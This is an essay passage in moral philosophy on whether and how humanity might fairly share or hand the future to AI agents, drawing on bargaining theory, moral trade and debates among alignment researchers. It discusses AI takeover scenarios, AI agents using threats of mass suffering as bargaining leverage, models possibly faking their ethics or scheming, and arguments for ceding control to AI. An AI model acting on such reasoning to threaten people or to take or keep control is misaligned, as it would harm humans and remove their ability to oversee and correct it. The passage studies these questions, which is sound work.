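In Rawls's original position, a "veil of ignorance" hides the parties' wealth, talents and moral beliefs from them, so none can insist on terms that favor the strong. Binmore (2007) compares their uncertainty to a lottery in which anyone might draw last place. Rawls connected the original position to Kant's moral philosophy, but Binmore calls this connection window-dressing. He thinks the original position appeals to people because it matches norms of fairness they already have.

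Harsanyi's imaginary observer is in much the same position and picks the highest average. Rawls gave the parties no probabilities and thought they would protect whoever ends up worst off. If one human and one AI agent stand behind the veil, both methods select S. With 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI agents, Harsanyi's method selects A, whose average is 0.91, while Rawls's still selects S. With only humans behind the veil, both select H. The choice therefore depends on who is included behind the veil, and somebody has to decide that beforehand.

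Protecting the worst off is less sensitive to numbers, but a single agent can stop it from deciding between futures. If one party hates mixed worlds and scores S at 0, then the lowest score in every future is 0. Rawls compared people's positions by their "primary goods", such as liberties and income, which help with almost any plan of life, rather than by how far people get what they want. Energy and raw materials might be primary goods for both humans and AI agents. The parties could then divide resources fairly without comparing anyone's satisfaction, and let each agent use its share as it likes.

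The philosopher Iason Gabriel brought this tradition to AI alignment in 2020. He argued that the main task is to find principles people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who found that theory couldn't expect to convince everyone by evidence and argument, because, as Rawls observed, reasonable people go on disagreeing about how to live. If she designed a powerful technology around the theory anyway, she would impose it on people who reject it, and Gabriel warns that this could lead to domination.

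Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. The first is to look for principles that people may already share for different reasons. Some believe in human rights because they hold life sacred, and others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state. The second is to ask what people would choose behind the veil. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would probably want chances for human control, and might insist that it benefit the world's worst-off people. The third is to vote. He admits that each method has gaps. For example, rights against violence have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to health care or education would settle more but have less support.

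All the parties in Gabriel's argument are human, and AI is the technology they are making rules for. But if AI agents have values that count, his objection to domination seems to apply to them too. Principles that included them would probably have to guarantee less. A paperclip maximiser doesn't need health care. It could accept a ban on attacking its neighbours, but only because it makes more paperclips in peacetime. Rawls called this kind of agreement a *modus vivendi* and contrasted it with an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different outlooks support the terms on moral grounds. A *modus vivendi* is less secure, because the maximiser would lose its reason to keep the peace as soon as it could win a war with few losses.

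### Trading across moral views

An agreement can also leave both sides better off by their own standards even if they share no principle. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul cares about poverty but not about animals. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

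Trade can work even when people want opposite things. Suppose Rebecca plans to give \$1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give \$1,000 to a campaign for gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out, so both would do better to give the money to Oxfam, which they both support. The trade can still make sense if they are somewhat overconfident. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other, each expects the two donations to achieve as much as \$500 given to their own side alone. If they trade, Oxfam gets \$2,000, so both should agree if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

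Ord also shows how people can reach a deal when no simple compromise is available. Suppose two friends can each spend Sunday working alone on their own cause, which is worth 4 to each of them, or work together on one cause, which is worth 10 to the friend whose cause it is and 3 to the other. Neither will agree to join the other's project for certain, but both should agree to toss a coin, which gives each an expected value of 6.5. Alternatively, one friend could join the other's project in exchange for a donation to a charity of their choice.

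Moral trade depends heavily on trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet when she isn't there, and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Ord thinks the second kind of trust is harder to secure, since even Paul may not know what he would have done. Trade can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop, and a developer might threaten to build agents with unpleasant goals so that others will pay the developer not to. Ord thinks people would stop offering such deals if they came to believe that the offers did more harm than good.

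### When trade could secure most of what each side wants

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider how far moral trade could shape the long-term future. They assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. They doubt that everyone will come to want the same future, which would make trade unnecessary. People agree today about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Small differences in values could still lead people to want very different futures, just as two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

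MacAskill and Moorhouse think moral convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct view might seem so alien to most people that they wouldn't act on it, or would rather not learn it. If it is false, nothing guarantees that people will reach the same view through reflection, and even those who want only bliss may disagree about what it is.

MacAskill and Moorhouse would expect convergence if something about the world led very different minds to the same values. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for any other, or having a valuable experience might incline anyone to recognise its value. Either influence would affect AI systems and aliens as well as humans. They therefore find it less plausible that humans will converge with one another while AI systems end up with different values. This casts doubt on the table's single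 column for human values. After enough reflection, the AI agents might come to share that column, or humans might need many columns.

If values don't converge, groups that want different things from the universe could still each get most of what they want through trade. Suppose one group wants a pleasant civilisation of a familiar kind, and another wants as much happiness as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also trade if they differ about when they want resources or how much risk they will accept. Sometimes a single outcome can satisfy both groups' values. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise.

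Trade achieves much less when both sides always want more resources and each has its own exact idea of how to use them. Similar values can even reduce the gains from trade. Two people who both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

The scores of 0.7 for S assume that some wants are limited or compatible. If both sides wanted as much as possible and nothing served them both, an even split would give each side 0.5, no better than a coin toss between H and A. The scores could also change over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everyone bargained now, many people could get most of what they want with fairly few resources. Once they were very rich, they might want more of something without limit and be much harder to satisfy.

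### Threats and concentrated power

The opportunity to bargain also gives people a reason to make threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Bob could decline an ordinary trade and be no worse off, but Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless he gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would be better if Alice had never been part of it.

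The Nash formula rewards such threats. Suppose the AI agents can credibly threaten to fill the world with suffering if talks fail, an outcome worth −3 to humans and still 0 to the AI agents. S then gives a product of 3.7 × 0.7, or about 2.6, while A gives 3 × 1, or 3, so the solution is A. Humans get nothing they value, the AI agents get everything, and nobody has to carry out the threat. Humans could make the same kind of threat if they found an outcome the AI agents hated enough.

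Carrying out threats would be worse still. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that using even a small share of the future's resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value, because terrible things may outweigh good ones or take fewer resources to produce. They also suspect that people with the best values would be less willing to threaten others and so would lose resources to those with fewer scruples. A legal system might prevent the worst threats, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would accept one or that it would last.

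Concentrated power blocks trade more directly. If a handful of people control the future, others have little to offer them, and the handful is less likely to include anyone with good values. Spreading power more widely helps but doesn't guarantee a good result, since a majority could ban things that it cares little about but a minority values highly. Even a minority that would be content with one galaxy in a thousand could get nothing if it has no say.

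### Neighbours who like paperclips

Many people would refuse to threaten or rob a neighbour even if they could get away with it. Carlsmith (2024) argues in *Being nicer than Clippy* that such restraint is a central part of human ethics, and that people forget it when they picture humans and AI systems as rivals who want to fill the universe with different things. A nice person who woke up among weak, unfamiliar aliens wouldn't kill them all to make room for something better. The aliens' wish to live would give her a reason not to, whatever she thought of their other wishes.

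Carlsmith imagines a society much like ours with one extra group, humans who like paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they spend most of their own money on making paperclips, which they keep in boxes in their back gardens. A liberal, in the broad sense of someone who wants people with different values to live freely side by side, will see no more problem with this than with stamp collecting. Carlsmith calls it "meddling" to object to what others do with things that are properly theirs. A utilitarian who wants to turn the paperclips into something more enjoyable has a meddling preference, and so does a paperclip maximiser who wants to melt down a neighbour's car.

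The example separates two fears about AI. One is that AI systems will kill people and take their property. Liberals have always allowed people to resist that by force, whatever the attackers want the property for. The other is that AI systems will come to control most of the future and use it for things humans find worthless. To isolate the second fear, Carlsmith supposes that the humans who like paperclips prosper by honest work until they are the most powerful group. Everyone else remains safe and has a large garden, but most of the galaxies become paperclips.

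He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. But he compares it to losing a race to settle empty land, not to an invasion, since nobody owned the galaxies. People who prefer joy and beauty may compete hard for the galaxies, but they don't have the same grounds for violence as someone defending her home. If a difference in values alone justified force, there could be no peace until everyone had the same values.

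Carlsmith would extend this tolerance to AI agents. Yudkowsky wanted to include all of humanity in his extrapolation process, partly to be fair and avoid "being a jerk". Carlsmith thinks the same reasons apply to sophisticated AI agents who already share the world with humans when someone makes the choice. If having different values were enough to exclude them, it would exclude many humans too. He is also inclined to include agents that may lack consciousness. He imagines aliens who examine human brains and conclude that humans lack whatever special quality the aliens care about. Humans would hardly accept that as grounds for mistreatment.

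Boundaries also supply the starting point that Nash's rule needs. If each side owns half the resources and could get 0.5 from its own half, both gain 0.2 by agreeing on S, and neither can demand more by threatening to attack. But somebody first has to decide whether to give each side half or each agent an equal share, which would leave humans with a small fraction if there were many more AI agents. Carlsmith admits that the details are difficult, and asks whether a government could tax rich paperclip makers to help poor staple makers. He also insists that nobody may torture a child or a digital mind, even on their own property.

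Boundaries aren't enough for a good future either, since everyone could respect property and vote on every law in a world without love, joy or even consciousness.

### Absent, powerful and unwilling parties

Most of the inhabitants of H, S and A don't exist yet, so they can't bargain, trade or own property. If no AI agents exist at the time of the choice, humans have nobody to negotiate with and can choose H. A trustee could speak for the absent AI agents, as a guardian speaks for a baby, but unlike the baby, these agents may never exist. Including everyone who might exist in the agreement would bring back the difficulties with potential people.

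A better reply is to make the terms conditional. Parents can't negotiate with a child they haven't conceived, but the law can settle in advance what they will owe the child. Existing agents could agree on how developers must treat any minds they create, and leave those minds room to renegotiate. This protects the AI agents of A if A comes about, but it doesn't determine whether A should come about. No agreement among people who already exist can settle that without favouring them.

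The objection that bargaining rewards power is harder to answer, as the discussion of disagreement points showed. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed that nobody should bargain with what they gained by making others worse off. Under that rule, the AI agents who threatened to fill the world with suffering would have to bargain as if they had made no threat. The rule is sensible, but it is what makes the result fair, rather than the bargaining, and a party strong enough to ignore the rule needs some other reason to comply.

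Both sides have a reason to commit to fair terms before they find out who will be stronger, as with Oesterheld's cake machine. If each side has an even chance of winning a future contest, it expects 0.5 without a deal and would gain by committing to S. Once one side is sure to win, it no longer has this reason. Carlsmith thinks there may be important stages at which humans and AI agents have roughly comparable power, at least in expectation, and that fair terms could then give AI agents a reason to cooperate. The terms would still have to bind the winner afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligent systems could make contracts very hard to break, which would help if both sides had signed before they knew who would win.

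Finally, some agents reject fairness itself. A conqueror may prefer a small chance of ruling everything to a generous share, and a zealot may think it wicked to let unbelievers live in peace. Carlsmith concedes that liberal tolerance is not a "neutral arbiter". It works out better for agents who can live with others, but its justification need not favour them, because the terms can offer the conqueror and the zealot the same rights as everyone else, and would not change if they and their victims exchanged values.

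The zealot can reply that equal rights are worthless to him because he wants a world without unbelievers. He is right, and no rule could satisfy both him and the unbelievers. But accepting fair terms requires less of him than converting. He doesn't have to share his neighbours' values, or even stop hoping that they will disappear, as long as he leaves them alone. The agent who hates mixed worlds could have a planet with only one kind of inhabitant, but could not impose this on the whole universe.

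## What each approach says about handing the future to AI

Most of the approaches considered so far can favour more than one of the three futures, depending on a choice the evaluator makes before comparing scores.

| Approach | Preferred future | Choice that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the preferences of everyone who exists, 8 billion of them human | H with fewer than about 3.4 billion AI agents, S with up to about 18.7 billion, A with more | When to count |
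| Average satisfaction of each future's inhabitants | H and A tie | To ignore population size |
| Total satisfaction of each future's inhabitants | A | To reward population size, and where to put zero |
| Avoiding frustrated preferences | H and A tie with an empty world | To treat a satisfied preference as no better than none |
| Equal weight for all possible agents | All three tie | To include every agent's opposite |
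| Equal weight for each type of values | S with one human type and one AI type, A with one human type and three AI types | How to divide values into types |
| One's own human values, with a share of concern for AI agents' wishes | H if the share is below 0.3, S up to 0.7, A above that | How much to care about what AI agents want |
| Nash bargaining between the two groups | S if failure would leave both with nothing, H or A if one side already has what it wants | What happens without a deal |
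| Highest average behind the veil | H with humans only, S with one human and one AI agent, A with 10 billion humans and 100 billion AI agents | Whom to put behind the veil |
| Best worst case behind the veil | H with humans only, S with both | Whom to put behind the veil |

S does well when humans as a group count as much as AI agents as a group, while A does well when every agent counts separately and AI agents far outnumber humans.

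All these verdicts assume that A contains nothing that human values rate highly. People who argue about handing the future to AI also disagree about this assumption. Some expect AI systems to want things that humans would also find worthwhile, and others expect them to want things closer to a universe full of paperclips, which humans would find worthless.

### Christiano's good successor

Paul Christiano, who argued with Soares about whether AI systems would be kind, asked in a 2018 essay which unaligned AI systems people could be happy to hand the future to. An unaligned AI system is one that is not trying to do what its builders want. Christiano set aside what would happen to people on Earth and considered how such a system would use the other stars and galaxies.

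Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must be worth at least that much. By human values, S is worth only 0.7 and A is worth 0.

Caring about AI agents' wishes makes the test easier to pass, but less than one might expect. Suppose an evaluator gives a share $c$ of her concern to those wishes, and an empty world scores 0 by both sets of values. A is then worth $c$ to her. An aligned AI could bring about whichever of the three futures she likes best. If $c$ is 0.5, she likes S best. S is worth 0.7 to her, and A is worth only about 71 per cent as much. A becomes a good successor when $c$ reaches 0.63, which means she gives the AI agents' wishes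 about 1.7 times as much weight as human values.

Christiano guessed that unaligned AI would recover about 25 per cent of the value that people would otherwise lose by building it, though he said that more thought could move the figure to 0 or above 90 per cent. An average of 25 per cent might mean that every unaligned AI would recover a quarter of the value, in which case none would be a good successor. Or a quarter of them might recover nearly all of it and the rest almost none, in which case it would be very useful to know how to tell them apart. Christiano thought that hardly anyone had worked on this question, and his best guess was that it was the most important one in moral philosophy at the time.

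Some outcomes may be worse than extinction, however. One commenter pointed out that an AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of worker programs that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them. Another observed that an AI with worthless aims would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed only humans if valuable alien life would otherwise arise in the part of the universe an expanding AI could reach. On the scale where extinction is 0, both outcomes could be far below 0.

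A third commenter thought a universe of paperclips would be "not really that bad", because humanity would at least have left a permanent mark. Christiano replied that the question is where such a universe falls on the scale from extinction to a flourishing world. Someone who placed it 99 per cent of the way to flourishing would have to call a paperclip maximiser a good successor. More facts about the AI would not settle the disagreement, because both were imagining the same outcome.

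### Children, corporations and aliens

Many people feel that humanity should be glad for its AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thinks these people are picturing AI systems as children who grow up to make their own strange sort of art. He finds it just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of some odd descendant of profit. He thinks that neither comparison is at all accurate, and that a slogan based on either can't replace knowing what a particular AI wants.

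He also separates two properties that people tend to confuse when they sympathize with an AI. The AI may deserve care because it can suffer, and it may have aims that would make the world better if it achieved them. It could have one property without the other. A toddler deserves care but shouldn't run a hospital, and an AI that felt nothing might want to fill the galaxies with happy creatures. Christiano thinks the AI's aims matter most for the long-run future, because they would determine what everything else was used for.

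Companies may soon be able to design AI systems to arouse sympathy. Christiano imagines a system with PepsiCo's aims that seems more human than humans do, so that anyone who objects to its taking over looks like a monster. He admits that people could also make the opposite mistake, since they have often been cruel to creatures that deserved better. He would treat AI systems kindly while we are uncertain about their feelings, but would not give them control of the universe out of kindness.

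Christiano argues that some unaligned AI systems would be good successors. He starts from the golden rule: he wants to help people and animals that can offer him nothing in return, largely because he would want their help if the positions were reversed, and he feels much the same about aliens. Humans have power over any AI simply because they got here first. If aligning AI is very difficult, a good cosmic citizen might prefer to hand the future to an alien mind rather than run a high risk of leaving the universe empty.

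Christiano would find this compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as humanity, and he describes a deliberately far-fetched way to build one. A civilisation simulates Earth and lets evolution run until the simulated inhabitants are slightly less advanced than their makers. It then shows them the real world and gives them control of it. Since they run on computers, they might think a thousand times faster than their makers and could survive an ecological disaster. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and gain another inside somebody else's simulation. He thinks they would all do better this way than by accepting a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

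Selfish civilisations would spoil the exchange by keeping their own world and taking a second one. The makers could therefore test civilisations and give control only to one that would do the same for others. If one in ten passed, they would need to test about ten. People also have a selfish reason to be generous, because they can't tell whether they are the makers or the ones being tested, and those being tested gain their freedom by passing.

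Christiano calls the scheme insane and hopelessly impractical as a way to build AI. A commenter added that a simulation uses less computing power than the civilisation running it, so control would pass to smaller and smaller civilisations unless the makers could predict behaviour without simulating it in full. Christiano answered that the makers could learn a lot by testing individuals and small groups. Even if he is right, the argument applies to minds that evolved as humans did, whereas companies train AI systems on human writing and commercial tasks. It isn't clear that such a system would offer anyone else the same bargain, so this is a weak argument for handing the future to the AI systems that people are likely to build.

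### Barnett's three moral views

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Barnett asked what each of three moral views implies about aligning AI and about delaying it.

Total utilitarians want as much welfare or preference satisfaction as possible, regardless of who has it. Aligning an AI with human preferences changes its preferences, but an unaligned AI would also satisfy preferences, its own. Barnett concludes that alignment work may be roughly neutral for total utilitarians unless it leads to more conscious beings or happier ones, which he doubts.

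He thinks humans are not very good utilitarians. Most of the animals people breed are for eating, and birth rates are falling around the world. Many people would protect a wilderness that could hold data centres full of happy minds. An aligned AI would serve a human population that might stay small and very rich, while unaligned AI systems might create far more minds with less wealth for each. He also expects the unaligned systems to have picked up many human moral concepts.

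On the second view, the survival of the human species is what matters. Alignment is then clearly valuable, and so is any delay that makes survival more likely. Barnett rejects this view as speciesist, but that objection won't persuade anyone who accepts Williams's defence of loyalty to humans.

The third view gives priority to people alive now or in the near future. They would benefit from AI that shares their preferences, but they may die waiting for it. Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones. In this model, the growth that AI might bring justifies a one-in-three chance of extinction if extra wealth keeps benefiting people as one standard formula assumes. If the benefits of wealth level off towards a ceiling, the growth justifies much less risk, unless AI also lets people live much longer.

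Barnett considers a hundred-year delay in curing ageing that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, a one-point reduction would save 80 million expected lives. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent all those deaths, a delay of around sixteen months would lead to as many deaths as it prevented, and a delay of a century would lead to billions. But a one-year delay that reduced the risk by five points would save about 400 million expected lives, while 60 million people would die during the delay. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore support or oppose a pause, depending on how much safer it would make AI.

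### Welfare made on purpose

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, replied that Barnett had overlooked the source of most of the value for a total utilitarian, which would be deliberate efforts by people or AI systems to create good lives. Greenblatt expects such efforts to produce far more welfare from the same computing power than an economy would produce as a by-product.

Suppose 99 per cent of all resources go to ordinary production and consumption, which yield 1 unit of welfare per unit of resources. The remaining 1 per cent goes to people who try to create as much welfare as possible and get 1,000 units per unit of resources. That small group then produces about 91 per cent of all welfare. The average human's indifference to utilitarianism would matter very little, because total welfare would depend mainly on whether anyone with resources wanted to create good lives and knew how.

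Greenblatt adds that this group might end up with more than its initial share. If 90 per cent of people wanted status, they might spend their wealth on beautiful land or the most impressive stars. The other 10 per cent could then buy most of the computing power cheaply. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for this kind of trade. It depends on the status seekers not caring about computing power.

Barnett answered that if an AI gives itself an extremely good experience, a utilitarian has no reason to value it less than one created out of kindness. Greenblatt agreed that the motive doesn't matter but thought that purely selfish agents would create few others. Ten billion people, however happy, are very few compared with the number of minds the universe could support. Neither could show what future humans or AI systems would choose, which is more a question of psychology than of ethics.

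Another participant, Rohin Shah, gave a simple model of why humans might still be the better choice. Suppose there are a million sets of values that use human moral concepts, and a thousand of them, including his own, occur among humans. An AI aligned with humanity would give his values a weight of one in a thousand. An unaligned AI would have a different selection from the million, and if that selection were random, the expected weight of his values, or of any others found among humans, would be only one in a million.

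Barnett asked whether the same reasoning should make Shah afraid of the next generation, whose values nobody knows either. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago, so it might not last another 500. Shah said he would worry about descendants who believed in glory through war, but he expects to have more in common with future humans than with AI systems because the humans will share more of his background. Barnett thinks that wanting many good experiences is a simple idea that many kinds of minds would come up with. Shah suspects that some humans are utilitarians because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and he isn't sure AI systems would have either.

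The same dispute came up in the comments on *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, a post that compares people who would keep the future small for their own comfort with residents who oppose new housing near their homes. One commenter distinguished the risk that AI will disempower humanity from the risk that it will prevent a large and flourishing civilisation, and thought the second unlikely because the AI systems would presumably build such a civilisation themselves.

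Another commenter guessed that human control would be about four times as good as AI control, and that the commenter's own control would be about three times as good as human control. The main reasons were that training might give AI systems very odd aims, while other humans might, on reflection, reach values similar to the commenter's. If AI control is worth 1, then human control is worth about 4 and the commenter's own control about 12. The commenter would therefore lose about 8 by sharing control with the rest of humanity, and only about 3 more if AI took over. This is similar to how Carlsmith's trusted group shrinks to one person.

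If extinction has a value of 0 and human control a value of 1, the same guess gives AI control a value of 0.25, the figure Christiano reached for the share of value recovered. An AI with that value falls well short of a good successor. Handing control to it would be better than a gamble between human control and extinction only if the chance of extinction were above 75 per cent.

### Whether the successors would be conscious

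A total utilitarian who counts only conscious agents can't rank the futures without a view about AI consciousness. Let $q$ be the probability that the AI agents in the example are conscious. The expected totals, in billions, are

$$H: 10, \qquad S: 3.5 + 35q, \qquad A: 100q.$$

This evaluator ranks A first when $q$ is above 0.1. She could be 85 per cent sure that the AI agents feel nothing and still prefer A, because there are so many of them. An evaluator who wants the future to contain human friendship might prefer H even if she were certain that the AI agents were conscious. Better evidence about consciousness could change the first evaluator's mind, but changing the second's would take an argument about what matters.

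Barnett thinks consciousness will probably arise in any sufficiently complex mind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so if octopuses are conscious, as many people believe, consciousness may have evolved at least twice. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which would allow a computer to be conscious. Shah is less confident, because evolution had to fit learning and thinking into one brain, while engineers can separate them. In the usual training method, an outside procedure adjusts the model after it has acted, and the model doesn't receive the score as anything like pleasure or pain. Feelings like those that helped animals learn might therefore serve no purpose in such a system.

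Someone who thinks preferences matter even if no one feels them can ignore this dispute, but then has to respond to Carlsmith's example of an unfeeling paperclip factory. Christiano's distinction would still apply even if AI agents were conscious, because a hundred billion conscious agents might want something dreadful or do nothing for anyone else's welfare.

### How alien their aims would be

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that AI systems will probably behave more ethically than humans on average. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, and people still often benefit from it. Developers, by contrast, can reward AI systems for good behaviour on a scale no child has experienced, and can monitor them more closely than anyone can monitor a human.

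But an average AI wouldn't seize power, and the same essay argues that we should compare the AI systems that would with the humans who would. Suppose that 90 out of every 100 AI systems have decent values, and that 1 per cent of these would take over the world given the chance, compared with half of the other ten. Systems without decent values would then be responsible for about 85 per cent of takeovers. A takeover would also show that the training had failed in at least one important way. The essay says that such an AI might have aims so strange that it would do nothing worthwhile, and that this is less likely for a human, although a human who seized the world would probably also be much worse than most people.

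This reasoning doesn't apply in the same way if people hand over power willingly after examining the candidates. They would then need to know what an AI system values, and researchers have begun to test this. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The fit was better for larger models. Some results were disturbing. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) appeared to value lives in some countries much more than in others.

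Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in how researchers ask such questions can greatly change the results. For example, a forced choice gives a model no way to express indifference. If a person with no preference between saving a stranger in Peru and one in Kenya has to choose, and picks Peru every time, the fitted function will show a strong preference that they don't have.

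Even consistent answers show only how a model responds to questions. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might be faking its ethics, or predicting human morality without caring about it, though he doesn't think this is likely. Developers also mostly reward good behaviour in short tasks during training, and have little opportunity to see what an AI would come to value after long reflection. A system could agree with its developers about almost every present-day case and still reach conclusions they would hate. A human could do the same, but people have thousands of years of experience with what happens when humans change their minds.

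These results make it hard to give A any particular score by human values. But they count against treating every AI system as a paperclip maximiser, since models trained on human writing plainly have human concepts. A model can have these concepts without caring about what they describe, and the tests so far haven't shown how much any model would care once it no longer needed human approval.

### Handing over on purpose

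Some people think humanity should aim to hand over control once it can choose the right successors. Daniel Faggella, who writes about the future of intelligence, has popularised the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that people should gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. A worthy successor, in his view, would be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. A pluralist may wonder why an agent that can keep growing should have a better claim to the future than one that is content with what it has.

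The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, puts more weight on moral reasoning. On this view, AI systems could become wiser and more virtuous than people and make decisions fast enough to manage very rapid technological change. The right systems would change their priorities in response to good arguments rather than preserve twenty-first-century moral opinions. Bentham's Bulldog compares the arrangement to electing representatives and suggests that it might come about gradually if digital minds gained political rights and became the majority.

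The essay sets conditions for handing the future to AI. Researchers should have strong evidence that the systems aren't secretly scheming, and philosophers might judge whether they reason about ethics better than the best humans. The systems should have stable preferences but not try to fix them for ever, and they should do well at smaller tasks, such as running a company, before anyone trusts them with larger ones. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that current AI systems don't have stable preferences, which seems to conflict with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models' choices are increasingly coherent. Both claims can be true, since a model may answer a set of questions consistently today and still behave differently over a long period.

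The case for handing over relies on some bold guesses. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a compromise between reasonable moral views would achieve less than 10 per cent of the value of the best possible world, and that a world with no moral guidance would achieve less than 10 per cent of what the compromise would. If continued human control leads to the unguided world, it is worth less than 1 per cent of the best world. A handover with a one-in-fifty chance of the best world would then be better, even if it achieved nothing otherwise. On these numbers hardly any risk seems too great, but the commenter who put human control at four times the value of AI control would reject them.

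One of the essay's own examples suggests more caution. Total utilitarians think any extra life worth living improves the world, while critical-level theorists think it does so only if it is happy enough to pass some threshold. A universe filled with barely happy lives might be ideal to the first group and terrible to the second. A reflective AI that settled on the wrong theory could do enormous damage in good faith. People might not be able to tell whether it had made a discovery or a mistake, because they would be relying on it to reason better than they can.

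Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI to act like a parliament if there are no objective moral facts. Suppose that after reflection 50 per cent of humans would be total utilitarians, 20 per cent would accept a critical-level theory and 30 per cent would hold that creating happy people doesn't in itself improve the world. The AI would give these views seats in those proportions. Because only human views get seats, this proposal is much closer to an aligned AI, or to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, than to A, where the AI agents follow their own values. A pluralist who thinks that AI agents' values have standing could fairly ask why those values get no seats.

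The essay suggests that humans could keep the nearby region of space while AI systems use the rest to produce as much value as they can. An evaluator with the human values in the table might accept this if she mostly wants a good life for her descendants. But humans would then depend on the continued goodwill of the AI systems that owned the distant galaxies.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, warned in 2025 that ideas in favour of AI succession may spread because they comfort people. Someone who helps to build AI and fears that it will replace humanity feels less pain if they come to see the replacement as noble or inevitable. This is a good reason to be suspicious of one's own enthusiasm for succession, much as Cohen was troubled by the origins of his convictions. It doesn't refute the arguments for succession, and the belief that humans will always deserve to be in charge is comforting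 too.

### Keeping the options open

Christiano would still prefer an aligned AI to an unaligned one that was probably a good successor. With an aligned AI, people could keep thinking and hand over control later if that turned out to be right. If they handed over control first, they probably couldn't take it back. This advantage doesn't depend on which moral view is correct, so even someone who expects to favour A in the end has a reason to wait.

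Waiting does little harm if the very long run is what matters. Greenblatt estimates that getting advanced AI a year earlier would add about one part in ten billion to the resources civilisation could eventually reach. Waiting may be far worse for people alive today, as Barnett's example of deaths from ageing shows. Bentham's Bulldog worries instead that measures meant to postpone a handover make it less likely ever to happen.

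The value of waiting also depends on who decides in the meantime. Barnett objects that the argument for keeping options open favours the values of the human species, because the options stay open only for humans. People who die during the wait have no say in what their successors choose, and neither do AI agents that nobody has built. The humans who decide might also be just a company, a government or a single person. One commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* wasn't confident that even the US government would use control of the world well if advanced AI gave it that power.

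Let $r$ be the chance that whoever holds the options eventually chooses well, for a result worth 1, and suppose that the result is otherwise worth 0.1. Waiting is then worth

$$r + 0.1(1 - r) = 0.1 + 0.9r.$$

If the available AI would be worth 0.25, waiting is better when $r$ is above about 0.17. If the AI would be worth 0.9, $r$ has to be above about 0.89, and few governments would deserve that much confidence. The case for waiting is therefore strong while the available AI systems are doubtful successors, but it could disappear if people found a very good one and a small group had already taken control of the decision.

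A human ruler could rule out other futures as firmly as an AI could, by building systems that enforce one set of human values forever. People who want to keep the future open therefore have to prevent any small group of humans from doing this, as well as prevent AI systems from taking over. Temporary, limited transfers of authority to AI could help them learn more in the meantime. For example, a city might let an AI run its water supply for five years and keep engineers who could take over again. The city could reverse the arrangement only while those engineers still knew how to run the system and the AI would let them.
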